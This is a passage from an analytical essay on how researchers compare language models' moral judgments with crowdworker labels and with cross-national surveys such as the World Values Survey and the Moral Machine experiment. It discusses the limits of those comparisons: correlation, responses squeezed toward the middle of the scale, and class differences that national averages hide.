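However, the judgments came from a narrow group of people. In 2021 the researchers described their collection as "representative of people's morality and ethics". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the same judgments as coming "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US", and say that Delphi has limited cultural awareness.

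Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, while GPT-4 matched them on 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues regard the lower scores of general-purpose models as a sign that these models have limited moral sense. But they had trained Delphi on judgments from the same datasets, and GPT-4 may have disagreed with some of the workers. Comparing answers with a single set of labels can't show whether a disagreement reflects a moral mistake or a different moral outlook.

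*Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an opinion piece from the Carnegie Council, suggests that Delphi's judgments may have favored the rich. Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. A handful of questions can't establish a class bias, and Delphi may just have handled large numbers poorly.

Jiang and colleagues took their approach from an early proposal by John Rawls, who wanted to find the patterns in many people's moral judgments. They warn that crowd workers can share the same prejudices, and agree with Rawls's later view that principles of justice should correct popular opinion. They also suggest collecting judgments separately by country or language, to show what different communities agree on.

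### A separate key for each country

International surveys already provide keys of this kind. The World Values Survey asks people whether 19 things can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They include euthanasia and the death penalty, which ETHICS avoided as too divisive.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, compared 20 language models with this survey in 55 countries, and with a 2013 Pew survey that covered eight topics in 39 countries. Their main method has three steps:

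1. Average people's answers for each country and topic, and rescale the averages so that −1 means never justifiable and +1 means always justifiable. The World Values Survey gives 1,045 averages.
2. Ask the model to recall the country's norms on the topic, reason about whether the behavior is acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to +1. Do this five times and average the scores.
3. Calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the survey averages. It is 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no such relationship.

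Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the World Values Survey, at 0.90, and o1-mini the lowest, at 0.67. Across models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Squaring these averages suggests that the models' scores accounted for roughly 67% of the variation in survey answers in the West and 37% elsewhere. The models did worst in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap may have changed.

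EvalMORAAL tests a model's knowledge of what people in a country accept, not its own moral judgments. A model could describe Pakistani attitudes to divorce perfectly and still judge a Pakistani user's divorce as a Californian would. This knowledge is useful to an adviser, but it isn't the same as moral competence.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than it seems, because people everywhere condemn some things more than others. The hypothetical model below gives each topic the same score in both countries.

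| Topic and country | Survey average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing, country P | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Stealing, country Q | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Divorce, country P | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Divorce, country Q | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The correlation is 0.87, even though the model doesn't distinguish between the countries. The real models may have learned much more than this one. But a model that had learned only Western attitudes, and applied them to everyone, could also do well overall and show a gap between regions. Calculating the correlation across countries for one topic at a time would better test whether a model has learned how countries differ.

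The key also depends on how researchers treat missing answers. EvalMORAAL counts a refusal to answer as 0, the middle of the scale. If 70% of a country's respondents said that homosexuality is never justifiable and the rest refused to answer, the country would score −0.7 instead of −1. It would look more tolerant because some people didn't answer. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this pulls scores towards the middle.

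### Models that flatten differences

A model can also rank countries correctly but understate the differences between them. If it shrank every difference to a tenth of its real size, the correlation for a single topic would still be 1.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared how much moral scores varied between countries in survey data and in language models' output. The variance averaged 0.075 in the World Values Survey, compared with 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. Countries disagreed most about sex before marriage, with a variance of 0.219, but no model's variance on that topic exceeded 0.014. In two models' scores, homosexuality was among the topics on which countries agreed most, though it was among the most divisive in the survey.

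The study provides almost no evidence about current models. It tested GPT-2 and other very small models, the largest with 774 million parameters. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". Differences in probability aren't in the same units as survey answers, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself show flattening.

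A more telling result is that the models' scores didn't reliably vary more on topics that divide countries more. When asked whether two countries had similar views, the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The models may have contained so little information about national attitudes that there were no differences between countries to flatten.

### Ratings after reasoning

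One result from EvalMORAAL suggests that a model's reasons reflect more than cultural bias. EvalMORAAL scored 20 models both on the ratings they gave after written reasoning and on the probabilities they assigned to contrasting sentences, without any written reasoning. For every model, the ratings given after reasoning correlated more strongly with survey answers, by an average of 0.10 for the World Values Survey and 0.17 for the Pew survey. If written reasons served only to please educated graders, writing them first shouldn't help a model predict what people in Nigeria or Brazil think.

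However, only one of the two methods asked for a number, so reasoning was not the only difference between them. EvalMORAAL never asked for a number without reasoning, but *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) did. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o.

| How researchers obtained GPT-4o's scores | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
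|---|---|---|
| Number without reasoning (*Exploring Cultural Variations*) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Sentence probabilities without reasoning (EvalMORAAL) | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Number after reasoning (EvalMORAAL) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Reasoning can't explain the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.89, because GPT-4o reached 0.80 in EvalMORAAL without it. Other differences between the studies, such as the wording of the prompts, must also matter. The reasoning also began with recalling a country's norms, which is closer to looking up facts than to moral argument. o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, came last on the World Values Survey.

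Each model also marked the other 19 models' explanations valid or invalid, without being shown the country or topic. Models whose explanations were marked valid more often also tended to match the World Values Survey better (a correlation of 0.74). The correlation with the Pew survey was weaker, at 0.39, and could be due to chance.

So marks for reasons can carry some information about verdicts, at least when the verdict is a prediction of what a country's people think. This may simply be because more capable models write better explanations and know more about the world. The marks would still be informative in that case, but this wouldn't show that they are fair to people who explain themselves differently.

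### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, used an online game to collect about 40 million decisions on self-driving-car dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. The data gave researchers another way to compare models' judgments with those of many populations.

MINT Research describes two later studies that put such dilemmas to language models. One used 107 languages and found no strong evidence of "language inequality", where models do worse in some languages than in others. This could be because the models understand the dilemmas well in every language, or because local attitudes don't affect their answers in any language.

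The other study tested 52 models. Larger ones generally came closer to human preferences, but updating a model sometimes moved it further away. The models also tended to exaggerate those preferences. The study measured how much a feature, such as being the larger group, changes a group's chance of being spared. If people spare the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, the effect is 0.6. For some features, the human effect was about 0.6 and GPT-4's was above 0.9, which means GPT-4 chose as most people did more than 95% of the time.

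A key that recorded only the majority's choice would give GPT-4 full marks and hide the exaggeration. The exaggeration isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because a person who believes in saving the most lives would also choose the larger group every time, and a figure of 80% may mean that four people in five believe this. But a model that advises millions of people would almost never express the view of the remaining fifth.

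### Class within the national average

That minority may come largely from one social class, which a national average would conceal. The table shows how much an average can hide, using the percentage of the harmless but offensive acts that adults in the 1993 study called wrong. Its averages weight both classes equally.

| City | High SES | Low SES | City average | Gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
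| Philadelphia | 40% | 85% | 62.5% | 45 points |
| Porto Alegre | 59% | 78% | 68.5% | 19 points |
| Recife | 63% | 91% | 77% | 28 points |

The city averages differ by at most 14.5 points, less than the smallest gap between classes. A model that predicted 62.5% for Philadelphia would match the city's average but be 22.5 points off for each class. The gaps are probably smaller for acts such as theft, since the researchers chose these stories to separate offense from harm.

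None of the comparisons above between models and surveys looked at schooling or income. The study of flattening kept only people's countries and answers from the survey data. Mohammadi and colleagues say that the averages in EvalMORAAL hide differences between city and countryside, between generations, and between minorities and majorities, but they didn't measure these differences.

Some players in the Moral Machine experiment reported their education and income, and neither made much difference to whom they spared. This is somewhat reassuring about dilemmas of this kind. But the players were volunteers, mostly young men who had been to college, so the sample included few people with the least schooling. The dilemmas also involve a death whatever the player chooses, whereas the class differences found in 1993 concerned acts that hurt nobody.

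Scoring only judgments could be harder on less educated people than scoring reasons, because the class difference found in 1993 was clearer in people's verdicts than in their reasons for the same verdict. If the answer key had been the Philadelphia students' majority verdicts, a low-SES adult who condemned most of these acts would have lost marks, however well she explained herself. Leaving the acts out would avoid this penalty, but the test would then not cover a part of morality that she takes seriously.

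The World Values Survey records people's education, so researchers could average the answers of graduates and of people who left school early separately in each country. They could then ask models for their own verdicts, without naming a country, and see which group the models matched better. If models were consistently closer to the graduates, that would be direct evidence of a class bias in their judgments, which could not be the result of graders preferring a certain style of prose.
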